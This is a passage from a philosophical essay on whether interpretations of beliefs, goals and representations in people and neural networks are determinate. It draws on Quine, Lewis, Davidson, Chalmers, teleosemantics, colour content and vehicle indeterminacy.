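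David Lewis offered two further constraints. One is charity, the principle that an interpreter should credit people with beliefs and desires that are reasonable given their experience. An interpretation can preserve the truth of what people say and still violate this principle, for example by crediting someone who looks out of a window in London with beliefs about Everest that they have no reason to form. The other constraint is that words tend to refer to natural properties, those that mark real similarities between things. Being foggy is more natural than being the partner of something foggy, so this constraint favors the ordinary scheme.

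Quine agreed that a linguist should prefer translations that refer to whole, lasting objects such as rabbits. But *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes him calling this preference the linguist's "own imposition, toward settling what is objectively indeterminate". Lewis needs naturalness to be part of what makes an interpretation correct, and Quine could deny this while accepting every fact about which properties are natural. Researchers who prefer sparse circuits or linear maps likewise need a reason to think that these features help make an interpretation correct. They also cannot assume that a network's categories are the ones people find natural, since one of the image classifiers described earlier relied entirely on the position of a single added pixel.

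Donald Davidson accepted that several schemes of reference are equally good but denied that anything is missing as a result. He compared them to temperature scales. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and neither number is more correct. An oven at 40 degrees Celsius is at 104 Fahrenheit, so whether it is "twice as hot" as the room depends on the scale. The facts are whatever holds on both scales, for example that the step from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is as big as the step from 40 to 60.

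The comparison works well when a rule converts one scheme into the other, as the proxy function does. Rules also convert between Massey's two manuals and between two sets of coordinates for the same activations. The comparison works less well for Quine's thesis about sentences if no rule converts one manual into the other. It doesn't apply to sorting and duplicate-checking, since neither converts into the other.

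### Reading beliefs and goals from an AI system

Lewis and Davidson called the task of working out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from scratch "radical interpretation". Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a version for AI systems. He wants to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case, because a list of active concepts doesn't show what a system believes or wants. A model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A system that represents a group of people as often being refused loans may believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

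Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew every physical fact about him. Davidson's interpreter knew only behaviour. Chalmers adds a computational version of the problem, which starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and relevant facts about its surroundings. Nobody could collect all the facts about Karl, but researchers can come close for a network. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of the system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move.

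Chalmers identifies two principles that philosophers use to assign content, and finds both in current interpretability research. Under the information principle, a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, and probes detect these correlations. Under the use principle, a state represents what it leads the system to deal with, and interventions test this. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then gave travel advice consistent with that location, but it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". It is therefore doubtful that the edit gave the model an ordinary belief about where the tower is.

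The chess log shows how rival interpretations could return. An interpreter who sees only the program's moves could replace "goal: win" and "this move will win" with "goal: lose" and "this move will lose", and both logs would predict the same move. Internal evidence helps if some state usually has high activation in positions from which the program goes on to win, because reading that state as "will lose" would make the program wrong nearly every time. But rejecting the second log for this reason relies on a principle of charity, which doesn't come from the activations.

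Content may also depend on facts outside the network. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in rivers and seas is a substance other than H₂O. People there use "water" for that substance, even if their brains work exactly like ours. If this is right, two identical networks in different surroundings could have different beliefs, and no test of the networks alone would reveal the difference. Chalmers suggests including the environment in the evidence where possible. Otherwise, researchers can settle for narrow content, which depends only on internal states. They might describe it as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

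### A horse, or a cow at night

Suppose a state in an image classifier becomes active for 990 pictures of horses and 10 pictures of cows at night. If a state means whatever it correlates with, the best label is "horse or cow at night", which fits all 1,000 pictures. The state was then never wrong, although we would like to say that it means "horse" and was wrong ten times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Choosing labels by fit always favours the longer one, so correlation alone can't explain how a state could misrepresent anything.

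One solution appeals to function. A heart makes a thumping noise and pumps blood, but only pumping helps explain why hearts evolved, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has that function but fails to perform it. According to teleosemantics, which Ruth Millikan helped develop, misrepresentation is a similar failure. A state that evolved to indicate horses still means "horse" when a cow triggers it. For an artificial network, training would take the place of evolution.

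Interventions can make such claims more precise. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar describes Karen Neander's analysis of cells in a toad's visual system that trigger hunting. The cells respond to a small, elongated strip of cardboard moving lengthwise, but not to food that lacks those features. Neander therefore takes the content to be "small, elongated and moving lengthwise" instead of "food" or "worm". The same test might show that the classifier's state means "horse-shaped outline", in which case responding to a dark cow with that outline would not be a mistake.

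Training may not decide between the remaining labels. If the training pictures included no cows at night, the state was equally useful for indicating a horse and for indicating either a horse or a cow at night. Training also rewards the whole network's output, not the accuracy of each unit. A network could recognise horses perfectly by combining units that each respond to several unrelated things, and perhaps no single unit would have the function of indicating horses. For a language model trained to predict text, a false sentence may not even count as a failure, because it may have been a good prediction.

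The other solution looks at what happens after the state becomes active. Suppose an image generator is restoring a dark, blurred picture. If the state leads it to add a mane, it has treated the animal as a horse, and the mistake shows up in the restored picture. If the state leads it to add a mane half the time and horns the other half, "horse or cow" is a better label. Researchers can collect this evidence for networks, but interpreting it requires knowing what the later states stand for. An analyst who changes one label can often change the others to match, as Quine's rival translator did with "same". Chalmers notes that accounts based on use leave many such indeterminacies, and that philosophers increasingly combine use with information.

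### What colour states stand for

Even if the wrong object never triggers a state, that state could represent any of several things. A tomato's surface reflects some wavelengths more than others, and when someone looks at it, the reflected light reaches her eye and changes her visual system. Her colour state might represent the surface's reflectance, the light that arrives, or the tomato's power to cause a certain experience in people like her.

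Appealing to function doesn't immediately settle whether colour vision represents surfaces or the light from them. Neander accepts that if evolution selected a system for doing one thing by doing another, it selected the system for both. The visual system responds to surfaces by responding to light, so responding to each is one of its functions. One can go further and argue that no fact settles which of the two it represents. Colour vision seems to be modular, meaning it works largely in isolation from what the person knows. It passes on its results but not the steps that produced them. The rest of the mind would then use a result in the same way whether it stood for the surface or the light.

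Peter Schulte's reply, which Balthazar sets out, is based on colour constancy, the tendency of surfaces to keep their apparent colour when the lighting changes. Suppose that surface A reflects all the light that hits it and surface B reflects half. In lighting of strength 6, they send 6 and 3 units to the eye. When the lighting drops to 3, they send 3 and 1.5. If A still looks white and B still looks grey, the colour states track the surfaces, not the amounts of light. These states would also have had surfaces in common in the circumstances in which the system evolved.

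Balthazar objects that the light also has something in common in both cases, since A sends the most light to the eye and B sends half as much. A simple visual system could achieve constancy by treating whatever sends the most light as white. If the lighting becomes uneven, with 3 units falling on A and 9 on B, the eye receives 3 units from A and 4.5 from B, so B looks white and A looks grey. We could say that the system misrepresents the surfaces, or that it correctly represents which patch sends the most light, just as we could describe the case of the horse and the cow in either way.

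Schulte also requires the content to be the most natural of the candidates, which might favour a property of the surface over a comparison between patches of light. Balthazar replies that the properties of surfaces are no simpler. In many materials, the light a surface absorbs depends on differences between the energy levels of its electrons, which are also comparisons. Reflectance also results from quite different physical mechanisms in different materials, so it isn't clearly a natural property either.

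Balthazar's visual system is deliberately crude, but the same difficulty arises for every visual system, because they all get their information from light. Some property of the light will therefore always accompany a given colour state, even if it is only the property of producing that state. Because this match is guaranteed, it isn't evidence that the state represents light. People use colour to find ripe fruit in both sun and shade, which favours the view that colour states represent properties of surfaces. But this use doesn't favour reflectance over the power to look red to people, because a fruit picker could rely on either property equally well.

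Mendelovici and Bourget (2020), in *Kolors Without Colors, Representation Without Intentionality*, argue that introspection counts against Neander's claim that colour states represent reflectances. A tomato seems to have a simple red quality, not a tendency to reflect certain wavelengths. This counts equally against the view that colour states represent a power to cause experiences, so it doesn't decide between the two. They also point out that red looks more like violet than like yellow, but the corresponding reflectances are not similar in the same pattern. They conclude that colour states represent simple qualities, which may not belong to any real object.

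People would say "it looks red" whichever account is true, so their saying it can't settle this. The experience itself is better evidence, but even if red doesn't seem to be a reflectance, the experience may still represent one, just as our thoughts about water may be about H₂O although water doesn't seem to be made of molecules. Mendelovici and Bourget defend introspection by noting that we can tell whether we are thinking of a beach or a volcano. That is much easier than telling a reflectance from a simple quality that always accompanies it. The argument from similarity is stronger, but only if colour states have to preserve the similarities between the things they represent, which Neander doesn't require.

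They are more persuasive about the need for a test that doesn't presuppose one of the rival theories. Neander requires perceptual states to be causally sensitive to what they represent, which already assumes that causes help to determine content. Mendelovici and Bourget suggest that ordinary thoughts and experiences may be "about" things in one sense, while the states that cognitive scientists describe represent things in another sense. Content in the second sense might be partly indeterminate even if content in the first is not. Researchers who study networks mostly rely on the second sense, because they can't introspect on a network's states or take its reports at face value.

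### Content as a gloss on real vehicles

Some philosophers accept that the facts don't determine content but still try to keep representation scientific. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, attributes such views to Frances Egan, Nicholas Shea and Daniel Burnston. On these views, the vehicle is a real pattern of activity, while its content is at least partly a gloss that researchers add for their own purposes. A biologist interested in feeding may describe a frog's cell as detecting food, and one interested in optics may describe it as detecting small, dark, moving dots. They can still agree about which cell it is and what it does. This view of content is pragmatic in the same way as the pragmatic view of explanations for the exclusive-or networks.

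Mace replies that the vehicles are indeterminate too. Scientists usually accept that something is real if they can find it again with other tools, at other times and in other individuals. To find a pattern again, they must know which differences matter. If a neuron fires in bursts, the vehicle might be each electrical spike, the timing of the spikes or their average rate. If the vehicle is a group of neurons, nobody knows whether adding one more cell describes the same vehicle better or picks out a different one. Neuroscientists average and smooth their data until the patterns match. Mace thinks this is good science but weak support for realism, because smoothing may discard details that the brain relies on, or create patterns that it doesn't use.

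In *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience*, Mace separates this problem of blurred boundaries from the problem of choosing between kinds of vehicle. Researchers have attributed stored memories to molecules, connections between neurons and groups of neurons. Experiments tend to change several of these at once, so they can't easily show which one carries the memory. She describes both problems as gaps in knowledge and takes them as a reason for pragmatism about vehicles as well as content. But gaps in knowledge amount only to underdetermination, so there may still be a real vehicle to find.

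Researchers who study artificial networks avoid some of these difficulties because their tools are exact. But they still have to decide which activations belong together, as GPT-2's many name-completion circuits show. Mace cites Shea's 2007 conditions for identifying vehicles in artificial networks. A description of a vehicle should capture a property that the network uses to do its task, ignore the particular weights, apply to other networks trained on the same task and help explain success on new inputs. A feature that appears in only one autoencoder run would have trouble meeting these conditions. Two circuits with different connections might count as one vehicle, but only if researchers could show that their differences do not affect how the network does the task.
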